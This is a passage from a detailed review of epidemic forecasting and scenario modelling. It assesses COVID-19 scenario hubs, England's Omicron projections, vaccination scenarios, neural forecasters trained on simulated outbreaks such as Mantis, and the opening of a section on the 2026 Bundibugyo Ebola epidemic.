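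They compared the scenario ensemble with a baseline that held weekly counts at their starting level and with the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts from four weeks earlier. In the last two columns below, a ratio under 1 means the scenario ensemble had the better weighted interval score.

| Weekly count | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | Coverage of the median team's | Score relative to no change | Score relative to four-week forecast |
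|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The ensemble's projections were much more reliable than a typical team's, but the paper's description of their coverage as "near target levels" is generous. Outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals about 20% of the time instead of the expected 5%, even in weeks chosen because the assumptions were nearly right.

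Neither comparison is entirely fair. The four-week forecasts used newer data for most of the period, and a hospital planning six months ahead can't wait for them. But the researchers chose the closest scenario after the fact, which favours the ensemble over a baseline with only one version.

Selecting the closest scenario was also an imperfect way to isolate model error. If it had worked well, the chosen weeks would usually have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues concluded that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They had no adequate data on compliance with distancing, for example, so a scenario could match vaccine coverage but be wrong about behaviour.

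Turning points were harder to predict than totals. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time about whether counts were rising, flat or falling, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of increases, the periods when hospitals need warning. The ensemble's 95th percentile identified 46% of increases but produced more false alarms.

The Delta wave in summer 2021 shows that projections can fail even when scenario assumptions are correct. The assumptions in Rounds 6 and 7 bracketed Delta's transmissibility, yet the projections missed the wave's size and timing. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta's serial interval and severity differed from those of earlier variants, and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in cases. Round 13 also performed poorly, although its waning assumptions agreed with later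 research. Some models were very sensitive to the shape of the waning curve, even with the average duration of immunity held constant.

The two Omicron rounds did much better, and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues are not certain why, but they note that early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios. The factors driving the epidemic also varied little over those months, because Omicron's immune escape was high and people's behaviour was fairly stable. The last three rounds evaluated, from later in 2022, were roughly right about the size of coming waves but less accurate about their timing.

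### Britain's Omicron scenarios

English modellers faced Omicron a few weeks before the Hub released its projections. In December 2021, Omicron cases were doubling about every two days. Ministers had to decide whether to go beyond "Plan B", a set of measures that included face masks and working from home.

On 15 December, SPI-M-O summarised what might happen if England kept Plan B. Hospital admissions would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day, figures that SPI-M-O said were "not forecasts or predictions". England avoided a lockdown, so the main policy assumption held. Admissions peaked at 2,370 on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Covid hospital admissions fall below 1,000 for first time*. That was below SPI-M-O's whole range and well below the previous winter's peak of 4,134, reported in The Independent's *Covid-19 hospital admissions in England rise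 to highest level since January*.

In the same statement, SPI-M-O also made a forecast, calling it "highly likely" (a probability of 80–90%) that there would be 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. The actual number passed 2,000. The forecast was slightly too low two weeks ahead, but the scenarios put the peak too high because the wave stopped growing much sooner than they implied.

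#### The argument about severity

The dispute began with a study that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) released on 11 December. Its median peaks ranged from 2,410 to 7,190 admissions a day, as The London Economic (2021) reported. The most pessimistic scenario projected 492,000 admissions and 74,800 deaths, according to LSHTM's summary. Every scenario assumed that Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta.

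In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, the journalist Fraser Nelson asked why the modellers had left out a milder Omicron, given the encouraging reports from South Africa. He cited a JP Morgan analysis in which COVID-19 patients would fill only 33% as many beds as at the January 2021 peak. Nelson attributed this to a change in one assumption, but the calculation both halved the hospitalisation rate and cut the average stay from eight days to three. Halving the rate alone gave a figure of 57%.

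Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, told Nelson, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson argued that this could exclude equally plausible scenarios in which no lockdown was necessary.

Medley and five colleagues replied in *SPI-M modellers* (The Spectator, 2021) that some groups had modelled a milder Omicron, and that nobody could yet tell which scenarios were more likely. Many South African patients had been infected before, so their milder illness might reflect immunity instead of a milder virus. Britain also had an older population and a different history of vaccination and infection.

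Part of the dispute was about what "as severe as Delta" meant. Barnard and colleagues explained that they had assumed equal severity in people with no immunity. Suppose 2% of infected people without immunity go to hospital, and 0.6% of those with some immunity. If Delta infects 1,000 people without immunity, 20 are admitted. If Omicron infects 400 people without immunity and 600 with some, about 12 are admitted. Omicron appears roughly 40% milder, although the risk within each group is the same for both variants. In the London School's model, this effect roughly halved the risk of admission for infected younger people and reduced it less for older ones.

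The claim that mild scenarios were missing is correct for the London School's first study but not for the advice as a whole. The University of Warwick team modelled Omicron at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of Delta's severity. SPI-M-O used Warwick's 20% and 50% scenarios in its summary of 15 December, and the later estimate fell between those two values.

#### Why the peak was so much lower

Keeling and Dyson (2024), members of the Warwick team, later reviewed the team's projections in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*. They estimated that Omicron was about 49% as severe as Delta (95% range 34–64%). Warwick's 23 December projection assumed 50% severity and measures similar to Plan B, yet it peaked at 13,600 admissions a day, almost six times the real peak. A wrong severity assumption therefore cannot be the main reason for the overestimate.

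A slowdown in transmission probably did more to lower England's Omicron peak than a shorter infectious period. Omicron's growth advantage over Delta fell by about half around 13 December in all seven of England's health regions, from roughly 0.4 a day to 0.2. In a simple SIR model with half the population susceptible, 4.4% of the population catches the virus on the peak day if growth is 0.4 a day, and 1.9% if it is 0.2. Keeping growth at 0.4 but shortening the infectious period by a third lowers the peak only to about 4.1%.

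When Keeling and Dyson ran their full model with their final estimates for Omicron but without the increase in cautious behaviour, the wave peaked at around 27,000 admissions a day. This figure may partly reflect errors unrelated to behaviour, because the model's single behaviour setting changes from week to week to fit the data and can compensate for such errors. Surveys recorded more testing and mask use and fewer contacts over Christmas, which supports a real change in behaviour. But they cannot show that caution accounts for the whole gap, and a faster booster campaign also helped.

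SPI-M-O had warned that voluntary caution could make a big difference, but neither modelling group initially tried to predict it. A later SPI-M-O statement added an illustrative scenario in which people chose to reduce their contacts from 28 December, but by then growth had already been slower for two weeks.

New data made some projections less accurate. The London School's most optimistic scenario of 11 December, which peaked at 2,410, was almost exactly right, perhaps because its errors cancelled out. Omicron then grew faster than projected, so the team raised its transmissibility in the model, and by 23 December the optimistic scenarios peaked at 4,000 to 7,000. When Keeling and Dyson refitted Warwick's model to successively longer records, most projections did not capture the true peak until the records ran to 11 January, almost two weeks after it occurred.

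Estimates of Omicron's severity also arrived too late to settle the matter. A study presented on 23 December put the risk of admission in South Africa at 20% of Delta's. Imperial College London's early estimate for England was 65–89%, and its *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England* called the reduction "moderate". A French team's scenarios of 22 December, however, assumed that Omicron was a half or a third as virulent as Delta. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* reports that these scenarios correctly indicated a continued high load on critical care in January and February but were too optimistic about the state of the epidemic at the end of 2021.

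The modellers had good reason to prepare for a severe wave before the evidence was complete, because waiting two weeks would have allowed seven doublings at the early growth rate. Nelson's complaint about the choice of scenarios is still strong, because a minister deciding whether to impose restrictions needs to see the conditions under which they would be unnecessary. SPI-M-O said it could not assign probabilities to the outcomes, but its statement that peaks under Plan B would generally be at least 3,000 was easy to read as a lower limit on what would happen. In *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*, Nelson later quoted Medley as saying that the people he advised had understood the distinction. That may be true, but the published table also reached newspapers and the public.

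### Vaccination scenarios since 2022

Vaccination scenarios are more directly useful than variant scenarios because officials can choose who is offered a dose. In Round 14, in July 2022, the US Hub compared a broad autumn booster campaign with a restricted one. In the scenarios without a new variant, the broad campaign prevented 348,000 admissions over 50 weeks, with a range of 64,000 additional admissions to 759,000 prevented. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub lists presentations of its results to the federal committees that advised on the boosters. The European hub that Sherratt and colleagues studied adopted the same approach in 2022 and covered 32 countries.

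By 2024 the US Hub was modelling viral evolution as a steady loss of protection. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Round 18, which ran from April 2024 to April 2025. Nine teams combined immune escape of 20% or 50% a year with three policies: no vaccine recommendation, vaccination of high-risk groups, and vaccination of everyone aged six months or over. All teams assumed an updated vaccine would arrive on 1 September and initially reduce hospitalisations by 75%.

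With high immune escape, vaccinating high-risk groups prevented 76,000 admissions, and offering the vaccine to everyone prevented 104,000. The broader policy prevented about 11,000 more admissions among people over 65, who were eligible under both policies, because vaccinating younger people reduced the spread of the virus.

Loo and colleagues later compared the projections with events. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained close to 95% of weekly death counts, better than in the Hub's earlier rounds. Many hospitals did not report admissions between May and November 2024, which limited the test of the hospital projections. However, the models projected the main peak for December or January, while the largest wave came in August and the winter wave was smaller. The scenarios assumed a constant rate of immune escape, but a variant with high escape spread in summer and one with very low escape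 spread in winter.

Round 19 tested whether vaccinating earlier would help. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination Campaigns* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports projections from eight teams for April 2025 to April 2026.

| Change in policy | Admissions prevented | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate high-risk groups from mid-August, compared with no vaccination | 90,000 | 53,000 to 126,000 |
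| Also vaccinate everyone else who is eligible | 26,000 more | 14,000 to 39,000 |
| Also start in late June | 15,000 more | −3,000 to 33,000 |

The case for offering the vaccine more widely is stronger than the case for starting earlier, because the range of benefit from an earlier start includes zero.

CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) compared a summer without a new variant to one in which a variant with moderate immune escape became dominant, although no variant with significant immune escape had done so since JN.1 in 2024. For winter 2026–27, the agency's model introduces the hypothetical variant at a random time between mid-September and mid-December and reduces the risk of hospitalisation by a random amount between 0% and 30%. Varying the date keeps a hospital's plan from depending on one guess about when the wave will start.

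### Checking a future that did not happen

Loo and colleagues argue that their projections are useful for comparing vaccination policies, not for forecasting. The comparison does look more certain than the totals. With high immune escape and vaccination for everyone, the 95% range was 400,000 to 1.2 million for admissions and 55,000 to 153,000 for admissions prevented. Much of the uncertainty affects both policies equally, so it cancels out when modellers subtract one policy's total from the other's.

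But a narrower range doesn't show that the difference is correct. Suppose one model projects 800,000 admissions with vaccination and 900,000 without, while another projects 800,000 and 1.1 million. If the country vaccinates and has 800,000 admissions, both projections match the outcome, even though one model estimates that vaccination prevented 100,000 admissions and the other 300,000. Agreement between teams doesn't show that the difference is correct either if they share an assumption. If the teams in Round 18 had assumed an initial vaccine effectiveness of 50% instead of 75%, the direct benefit would have been about a third smaller in every model.

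An error in the projected course of the epidemic can also affect the estimated benefit of vaccination. In the Round 18 scenarios, the vaccine became available on 1 September, but the real wave peaked in August. Vaccination cannot prevent admissions that have already happened, so the projected benefit was probably too high, even though the projected death totals were about right. Slightly higher vaccine uptake than the teams had assumed would have offset some of this error. A score for weekly deaths does not measure either effect.

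Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the contrasts between interventions. They suggest rerunning the old models with the conditions that later occurred, such as actual vaccine coverage. For Round 18, modellers could enter the real sequence of variants and uptake, check whether the models reproduce the August wave, and then run them again without vaccination. This would correct the estimate for known errors in the scenario's assumptions, but the result without vaccination would still come from a model.

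Researchers can check parts of that calculation with other data. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people can measure the direct reduction in hospitalisation, if they allow for differences in age and health. They are less useful for estimating the 11,000 avoided admissions that Round 18 attributed to reduced spread, because unvaccinated people benefit from that too. Comparing regions that started vaccinating at different times could measure this effect, if the regions were otherwise similar and few people travelled between them.

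Simulated outbreaks offer a stricter test of the method. Organisers could run an agent-based simulator many times with and without a booster campaign, so that they know both outcomes. They could then give modelling teams incomplete data from the early weeks and ask them to estimate the difference between the two outcomes. As in the Ebola forecasting challenge, the simulator should differ from the teams' own models.

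## Forecasting models trained on synthetic outbreaks, 2025–2026

The influenza model DEFSI learned to forecast from simulated seasons, but its simulator depended on years of influenza records, and no such records exist for a new disease. Researchers have therefore begun to simulate many possible diseases, assuming that any few weeks of a real outbreak will resemble part of a simulated one.

### Matching an outbreak to a simulated library

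The simplest of these methods adapts the method of analogues and does not need a neural network. In the method of analogues, a forecaster finds past curves that resemble the latest data and assumes that the next few weeks will follow the same pattern. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) replaced the past curves with simulated ones in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*.

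They ran SIR models with R0 between about 1.1 and 19.2, combined several epidemics into curves with multiple waves, and added noise. They then cut the curves into 18,387 short segments. To make a forecast, the program compares the last five weeks of real data with the start of each segment:

$$d_i = \sum_j \left|\Delta y_j - \Delta x_{i,j}\right|$$

Here Δy is the change in real cases from one week to the next, and Δx is the corresponding change in segment i. The program keeps the 4,422 segments with the smallest distance d and takes the median of the changes that followed them. Suppose weekly cases have been 100, 120, 150, 190 and 240. The program looks for segments with changes close to +20, +30, +40 and +50. If the median change in the following week is +45, the forecast is 285.

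The 4,422 matches are almost a quarter of the library, so the forecast is closer to a summary of what usually follows a rise or fall of that size than to the course of one very similar outbreak. A few unrealistic curves in the library have little effect on it, but the method will probably miss unusually sharp turns.

The researchers used a second set of simulated outbreaks, and no real data, to choose the number of matches and the segment length. The uncertainty ranges come from the method's recent errors. They follow a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + μ²/r, where μ is the forecast and the program estimates r separately for each number of weeks ahead. For a forecast of 1,000 cases with r = 4, the standard deviation is about 500.

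Murph and colleagues tested the method on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023. They gave it only the data available on each date and compared its forecasts with those that teams had submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub at the time. It had a lower average error than about 78% of the Hub's models and a better weighted interval score than about 76%.

Many Hub models did worse than a forecast of no change, so beating them is weak evidence of accuracy. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* that only 7 of 22 case models beat that baseline between July 2020 and December 2021. Stronger evidence is that the synthetic method also beat at least half of the ten best Hub models for any end date after October 2020. Its forecast ranges contained the actual values about as often as stated, though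 they were slightly too narrow at the 80% level and above. The developers acknowledge that they knew how the method was performing on real data while they worked on it and had far more time than the Hub's teams.

Simulated outbreaks can also help forecasters decide how to combine existing models. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Murph, Beesley and colleagues, 2026) presents epiFFORMA, an ensemble of nine simple models. The researchers ran the nine models on 60,000 simulated series and trained a program to predict the best weights from features of the recent curve, such as its growth rate and its distance from the last peak. The program weights the forecasts by their rank from lowest to highest, regardless of which model produced each one. On 11 real data sets, including COVID-19, measles and dengue, epiFFORMA's average error was 12% lower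 than that of an equally weighted ensemble. The gain was largest just after a peak and at the start of a surge. Before a peak, epiFFORMA did about as well as equal weights.

### How Mantis learns from simulations

Mantis is a foundation model, a model that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks without retraining. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained it on over 400 million simulated days, or about 200,000 outbreaks of 2,000 days each, and no real data.

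Three simulators produce the outbreaks, one each for diseases that spread from person to person, through insects such as mosquitoes, and through contaminated water. All are compartmental models with random transitions. In the person-to-person version, each susceptible person has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) of catching the infection on a given day, with

$$\lambda = \beta(t)\, s(t)\, m(t)\, \frac{I + \alpha A}{N}$$

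I and A are the numbers of infectious people with and without symptoms, and α is the infectiousness of the second group relative to the first. The factor s varies with the season, and m represents superspreading. The transmission rate β changes up to four times during an outbreak, which can start new waves. In a quarter of simulations, restrictions cut transmission by 40–80% after cases cross a threshold.

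A second program turns these infections into the kind of records a health agency would have. It applies most of the following steps in about 80% of simulations.

| Reporting problem | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Random error | Multiplies each day's count by a random factor, typically within about 10% of 1 |
| Missed cases | Starts with 5–40% of cases reported and moves gradually to 25–85% |
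| Delay | Spreads reports over several days, with a longest delay of 7–21 days at first and 2–7 days later |
| Weekdays | Cuts Sunday's count to about 40% of normal and raises Monday's by about 20% |
| Laboratory errors | Makes 0.5% of test batches only 70–85% accurate |

Because the share of cases reported usually rises, the network can learn that rapid early growth may partly reflect better testing.

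With the ranges above, the share of cases reported falls over time in only about 5% of the simulated outbreaks that include this step, and the longest delay never increases. In real epidemics, reporting can get worse, as it did in Saxony when hospitals fell behind in November 2021. In the Ebola forecasting challenge, a dip in reported cases led most models to predict a false peak. Mantis has therefore had little training on worsening reporting, which is especially dangerous for hospitals.

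The network has about 150 million adjustable parameters. It takes up to 112 weeks of past counts and produces 23 percentiles for each future week. Training minimises the pinball loss, which for percentile q is

$$\rho_q(y - \hat y) = \max\big(q(y-\hat y),\ (q-1)(y-\hat y)\big)$$

where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast. For the 90th percentile, an outcome 10 cases above the forecast costs 9 points, and one 10 cases below it costs 1. This pushes the network towards a value that only a tenth of outcomes exceed. Training takes about two days on one graphics processor, and a forecast then takes almost no time.

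### How well Mantis forecasts

In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Dudley and colleagues reported that Mantis had beaten all 39 models they tested and called it "ready for real-world use". In the January 2026 revision, they compared it with 48 models on the same six diseases: COVID-19, influenza, dengue, hepatitis B, smallpox and scarlet fever. They described its performance as "competitive", called Mantis an initial attempt, and wrote that more real-time testing would show where it performs well and where it performs poorly.

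The main test was forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths in the US states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico from April 2020 to November 2021. The researchers compared Mantis with the Hub teams' original forecasts and, as far as they could, gave it the data available at the time, which is fairer than using corrected data. The test produced about 22,800 forecasts, but they are far from independent because they all come from one pandemic and many states had waves at similar times.

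The first version also claimed that Mantis had a lower relative error eight weeks ahead than any Hub model had at four. Relative error is a model's error divided by that of a no-change forecast, which usually gets less accurate further ahead. For example, if a no-change forecast is wrong by 100 deaths at four weeks and 200 at eight, a model that is wrong by 80 deaths at four weeks has a relative error of 0.8, while one that is wrong by 150 at eight weeks has a relative error of 0.75. A hospital using the eight-week forecast would still be much further from the right number of beds. The first version also reported that Mantis's error in deaths at eight weeks was below the median Hub model's at four, which is stronger evidence.

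A forecast can be accurate about the size of a peak but wrong about its timing. Mantis predicted the height of the 2004 dengue surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas almost exactly, but placed it 18 weeks too early. A hospital that hired temporary staff for the predicted peak would have released them long before the actual one.

To measure the value of the simulations, the researchers trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, adding new data as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262% higher than Mantis's, which shows that a network with 150 million parameters can't learn much from a few months of one disease. The researchers didn't use this test to compare Mantis with a network trained on the large existing records of other diseases, which is a more realistic alternative at the start of a pandemic.

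### The Reservoir dataset

In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) released a simulator and a collection of 500,000 synthetic outbreaks, covering a billion simulated days. Each outbreak includes the true infections and the records an agency might have seen, such as reported cases, hospital admissions, occupied beds and virus levels in wastewater. It also includes the true daily reproduction number, so researchers can check their estimates against it directly.

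Users can choose which compartments to include, how long immunity lasts and when interventions start. They can simulate an outbreak with and without an intervention, or test how much a forecast improves when an agency adds wastewater sampling. By default, the program discards outbreaks that die out almost immediately, typically those with fewer than ten infections, and reruns the simulation. A model trained on this collection will therefore learn little about how often a first case fails to cause an outbreak, which is important to know when a new infection appears.

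Two omissions limit its use for hospital planning. People in the simulator don't become more cautious as deaths rise, except through programmed interventions, and hospitals never run out of beds. The records of occupied beds therefore show demand without the effects of overcrowding, such as patients being turned away or reports arriving late.

Dudley and colleagues write that public health agencies in multiple countries now use Mantis to support "outbreak awareness", but they do not name the agencies or describe any decision that the forecasts influenced. They also say Mantis is highly accurate on 16 diseases, ten more than in the January paper. The agencies' use of Mantis shows that they find it worth trying, but a dated archive of the forecasts they received would be much better evidence of its accuracy.

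### Real data, synthetic outbreaks and variant counts

Osthus and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested whether synthetic outbreaks are more useful than real records of other diseases. They trained the same type of neural network, a small transformer, on four sets of data:

- 2,167 real series for respiratory diseases such as influenza, mumps and tuberculosis, all from before 2020
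- simulated outbreaks, using total cases
- simulated outbreaks, with separate counts for each variant
- all of these together.

None of the networks was trained on COVID-19 data. Each used the previous 20 weeks of cases in a US state to forecast the next four, for dates from June 2020 to December 2022.

The simulated outbreaks came from MutAntiGen, an agent-based model in which a virus mutates as it spreads and people's past infections protect them less against new variants. New waves therefore arise without the modeller scheduling them. The researchers varied the settings widely, with ranges based on viruses such as influenza, measles, Nipah and dengue. They then made 20 altered copies of each run, speeding up some outbreaks and adding noise or missed reports to others. This produced 36,600 series of total cases from about 1,830 simulations.

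They also tested two kinds of input, each state's total cases and separate counts for each variant. The separate counts came from dividing the total in proportion to each variant's share of sequenced virus samples, and the network forecast each variant separately before adding the results. Suppose a state has 10,000 cases a week, 8,000 from an old variant that is shrinking by 20% a week and 2,000 from a new one that is doubling weekly. The total rises only to 10,400 after one week but reaches about 20,100 after three. The surge is much easier to predict from the separate counts.

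The table shows how consistent each improvement was. To allow for chance, the researchers recalculated the results 5,000 times with different random selections of states and dates.

| Change | How often or how clearly forecasts improved |
|---|---|
| Synthetic instead of real training data, with total cases as input | Over 75% of recalculations |
| Synthetic instead of real training data, with variant counts as input | Nearly all recalculations |
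| Real and synthetic training data together, instead of either alone | At least 75% of recalculations in every comparison |
| Variant counts instead of total cases as input | Improvement in every comparison, with 95% intervals that exclude zero |

With real training data and total cases, the weighted interval score was 0.77 times that of a no-change forecast. Using all the training data and variant counts lowered the ratio to 0.63, a moderate improvement of 18%. Old records of other diseases were therefore enough for much of the advantage over the no-change forecast. All the networks were overconfident, and their 95% intervals contained only 84–88% of outcomes between July 2020 and December 2021.

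Variant counts improved forecasts mostly around and after peaks. When the first Omicron wave peaked in New Mexico, for example, the networks that used total cases forecast little change, while those that used variant counts correctly forecast a steep fall. When cases were rising, the two inputs performed similarly, and total cases gave slightly smaller average errors. This is disappointing for hospitals, which most need warning of a rise, but an earlier forecast of the decline could help them decide when to resume postponed operations.

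#### Why the synthetic data helped

Accuracy improved up to about a million training examples and then levelled off. When all the networks had the same number of examples, those trained on synthetic or combined data were still generally more accurate, so the amount of data did not fully explain their advantage.

The researchers suspected that COVID-19 curves looked more like the simulated outbreaks than like those of older diseases. They trained a separate program to tell real pre-2020 curves from simulated ones, and it classified over 90% of 6,885 COVID-19 segments as simulated. Most of the old records come from established diseases, whereas MutAntiGen produces repeated waves as variants replace one another. Adding simulations therefore gave the network examples of a pattern that was rare in the older data.

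This finding supports using simulations to fill gaps in historical data and explains why the two sources worked best together. But the case for simulations depends on the next pandemic resembling them as closely as COVID-19 did. An outbreak that spread through close contact and stopped after one wave might look more like some of the historical records.

### Other ways to learn from simulations

Some researchers build more of the disease's structure into the network. A physics-informed neural network, for example, is penalized during training when its curve violates the equations of a chosen compartmental model. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) argues that one fixed set of equations cannot suit every disease and region. Its alternative, EpiRecipe, generates simulations from many compartmental models. The network learns typical patterns, called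 prototypes, and combines them differently for each new disease. In principle, it could treat an outbreak as partly like influenza and partly like something else.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can produce complete epidemic curves. During training, the program adds noise to known curves and learns to remove it. To forecast, it keeps the observed weeks fixed and fills in the missing ones. Influpaint applies this method to influenza. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) cites it among other approaches and argues that forecasters should prioritize models whose errors are independent of one another. Complete curves would suit hospital planning because each has its own peak, but realistic-looking curves can still give the wrong probability of a severe wave.

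A language model could also supply the behaviour that simulators like Reservoir leave out. The modeller describes a simulated person's age and job and the recent news about the outbreak, asks the language model whether that person would stay at home, and adjusts the person's contacts accordingly. This could produce the kind of voluntary caution that English modellers did not anticipate in December 2021. But the answers would be assumptions, and modellers would have to check them against surveys of what people do. A language model trained on accounts of COVID-19 might also reproduce the behaviour of that pandemic for a disease that people fear much more or much less.

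### Hindsight and unfamiliar diseases

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from outbreaks that were over before the researchers built their models. Even when researchers keep COVID-19 data out of the training set, what they learned from the pandemic can still shape their models. Dudley and colleagues designed their simulator to include "COVID-like pandemic dynamics" and cited COVID-19 studies for the ranges of the latent period (the time from infection to becoming infectious) and the duration of immunity. A team in January 2020 would not have had those studies.

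Osthus and colleagues have a better answer to this objection, because MutAntiGen dates from 2015 and was built for influenza, but they acknowledge that later choices about settings and reporting errors may reflect knowledge of COVID-19. They also used case counts as corrected by September 2023, while the Hub's ensemble had only the data available at the time. Four of their eight combinations of training data and input scored better than the ensemble, and part of that lead may come from the corrections. The combinations that used variant counts had a further advantage, since laboratories take time to sequence and publish virus samples. Osthus and colleagues say that these forecasts would not have been possible in real time.

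The epiFFORMA paper argues that modellers were interested in epidemics with several waves before COVID-19. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody would have simulated such epidemics, but it doesn't show that modellers in 2019 would have included enough of them or given them realistic timing.

A new disease may also fall outside the simulated range. In Mantis's person-to-person simulator, the transmission rate (β) is at most 0.235 a day and the recovery rate is at least 0.1. Before seasonal effects and superspreading, this limits the growth rate of infections to about 0.135 a day, so they take at least five days to double. Omicron's growth rate in England was about 0.4 a day in December 2021, but Mantis's COVID-19 test ended the month before and did not cover that growth. Ebola is even less like the simulations. At most 15% of simulated people with symptoms go to hospital, and at most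 30% of those die. The maximum death rate is therefore 4.5%, compared with about 71% in West Africa in 2014. The simulated latent period averages no more than five days, while patients in West Africa fell ill an average of 11.4 days after infection.

Dudley and colleagues reply that Mantis can forecast diseases unlike those it trained on. Hepatitis B can last for years, but the longest average infectious period in the training simulations is ten days. Mantis still beat statistical models fitted to the hepatitis records. This result is useful but limited, because the weekly count of a long-established disease may change slowly enough to predict without knowing how the disease spreads. The researchers also excluded series with 10% or more of their data missing, which removed most states from the tests on historical diseases. Those tests therefore provide little evidence of how well Mantis works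 in places with poor records, where it is supposed to be most useful.

Another reply is that a synthetic outbreak has to resemble the real one for only a short period to help forecast the next month. The synthetic method of analogues uses segments that cover five weeks of data and four of forecast, so even an unusual epidemic may be made up of segments similar to the synthetic ones. This is plausible when cases rise or fall steadily, but less convincing when a new variant or a lockdown changes their direction, because the previous five weeks may look the same as those of an outbreak whose trend continues.

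The best test would be to freeze a model and its simulator before an outbreak begins, publish each forecast on the day it is made, and score all of them, including those for places where the outbreak soon ended.

### Competition from general forecasting models

A good short-term forecast may not require knowledge of epidemics. *EpiCastBench* (2026) compares methods on many epidemic data sets, and two foundation models trained on time series from many fields, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, generally did best. On one set of Australian data, Chronos-2 had an error score of 0.115, compared with 0.167 for the best specially trained model and 3.9 for a naive forecast. But random forest, a simpler method, was slightly better on a Colombian data set, and another type of network led on most measures for chickenpox.

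Mantis is not among the 15 methods in that comparison. It did better than the original Chronos in its developers' own tests, but Chronos-2 is newer, so it is unclear which approach is now more accurate. General models may also have been trained on public COVID-19 records, which would give them an advantage in tests on those data. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same early data from an outbreak that neither was trained on.

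Even if a general model is more accurate, one trained on simulated outbreaks may still improve an ensemble. Suppose a forecaster's best model has a typical error of 20 beds. Averaging it with an equally accurate model reduces the typical error only to 19.5 beds if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a less accurate model, with a typical error of 25 beds, reduces the typical error to 16 beds if the two models' errors are independent. Researchers can compare the models' past errors to measure whether training on simulated outbreaks provides that independence.

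### Forecasts and what-if questions

A minister may want to know what will happen if schools stay open. Even an accurate forecasting model may be unable to predict this, because its forecast already includes the likely response to the outbreak.

Suppose 1,000 people in a city fell ill this week and cases are rising. In 70% of the simulated outbreaks with a similar history, officials impose restrictions and weekly cases fall to about 800 within a month. In the other 30%, they do nothing and cases reach 3,000. A model trained on these outbreaks gives a median forecast close to 800. If real officials act as often as the simulated ones, the forecasts will be well calibrated. But a minister who decides from the median that restrictions are unnecessary should expect 3,000 weekly cases, because the median reflects outbreaks in which officials imposed restrictions.

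Solving this problem requires a model that takes the planned policy as an input. Mantis does not, so better forecasting scores would not be enough. Its inputs are past counts, the type of transmission, the population, the date and related records such as hospital admissions. Adding a policy input would still not be enough if the model were trained only on real records. Governments usually impose restrictions when an epidemic is getting worse, so the model could wrongly predict that restrictions increase cases.

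A simulator can avoid this confusion, because the modeller can run the same outbreak with and without the restrictions. Reservoir allows this, so researchers could use it to train a network that takes a policy as input and predicts its effect. The predictions would still depend on the simulator's assumptions about how much the policy reduces contacts and how people would behave without it.

The modeller also has to know which simulated outbreak corresponds to the real one, and the first version of the Mantis paper describes a way to find out. The program searches the training data for simulated outbreaks that the network treats as similar to the real one, then reports their known settings, such as the share of infections without symptoms. In a test on a simulated outbreak, these settings were much closer to the truth than a random selection.

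That test used an outbreak from the same simulator, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in the simulator. Early case counts fit many pairs of R0 and infectious period, so the search can't identify the right pair from those counts alone. The same restrictions can end the epidemic under one pair but not under another. If the search returns both kinds of outbreak, averaging their settings would hide this difference, which matters most to the minister.

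Hospital stress tests need complete trajectories of admissions, because patients admitted in one week may still be in hospital the next, but Mantis gives separate percentiles for each week. Few outbreaks reach the 90th percentile every week, so the chance of a four-week total that high is usually less than 1 in 10. A planner who added up the weekly percentiles could prepare for a much rarer surge than intended. The simulated outbreaks used for training do contain complete trajectories, and a hospital could run those through its bed model after checking that they resemble the disease it faces.

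## The Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic of 2026: scenarios tested on a live outbreak

Researchers tested most models trained on synthetic outbreaks after the real outbreaks had ended. The Bundibugyo epidemic in the DRC allows a stricter check because modellers published their assumptions and projections within weeks of its declaration on 15 May 2026. The virus was still spreading in December.

### Many suspected cases, few confirmed ones

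The day after the declaration, the country had 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026). By 20 May there were 516 suspected cases and 131 deaths, but laboratories had confirmed only eight cases, from 13 samples.

Suspected counts include people with other illnesses, and confirmed counts leave out anyone who has not been tested. On 24 May there were 223 suspected deaths and 10 confirmed, a 22-fold difference. Confirmed deaths reached 62 by 2 June, probably in large part because laboratories were catching up, while WHO sharply reduced its count of suspected cases. At a CDC briefing on 5 June, Satish Pillai, who led the agency's Ebola response, said that such figures change as tests confirm some suspected cases and rule out others.

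### Estimating how many people had caught the virus

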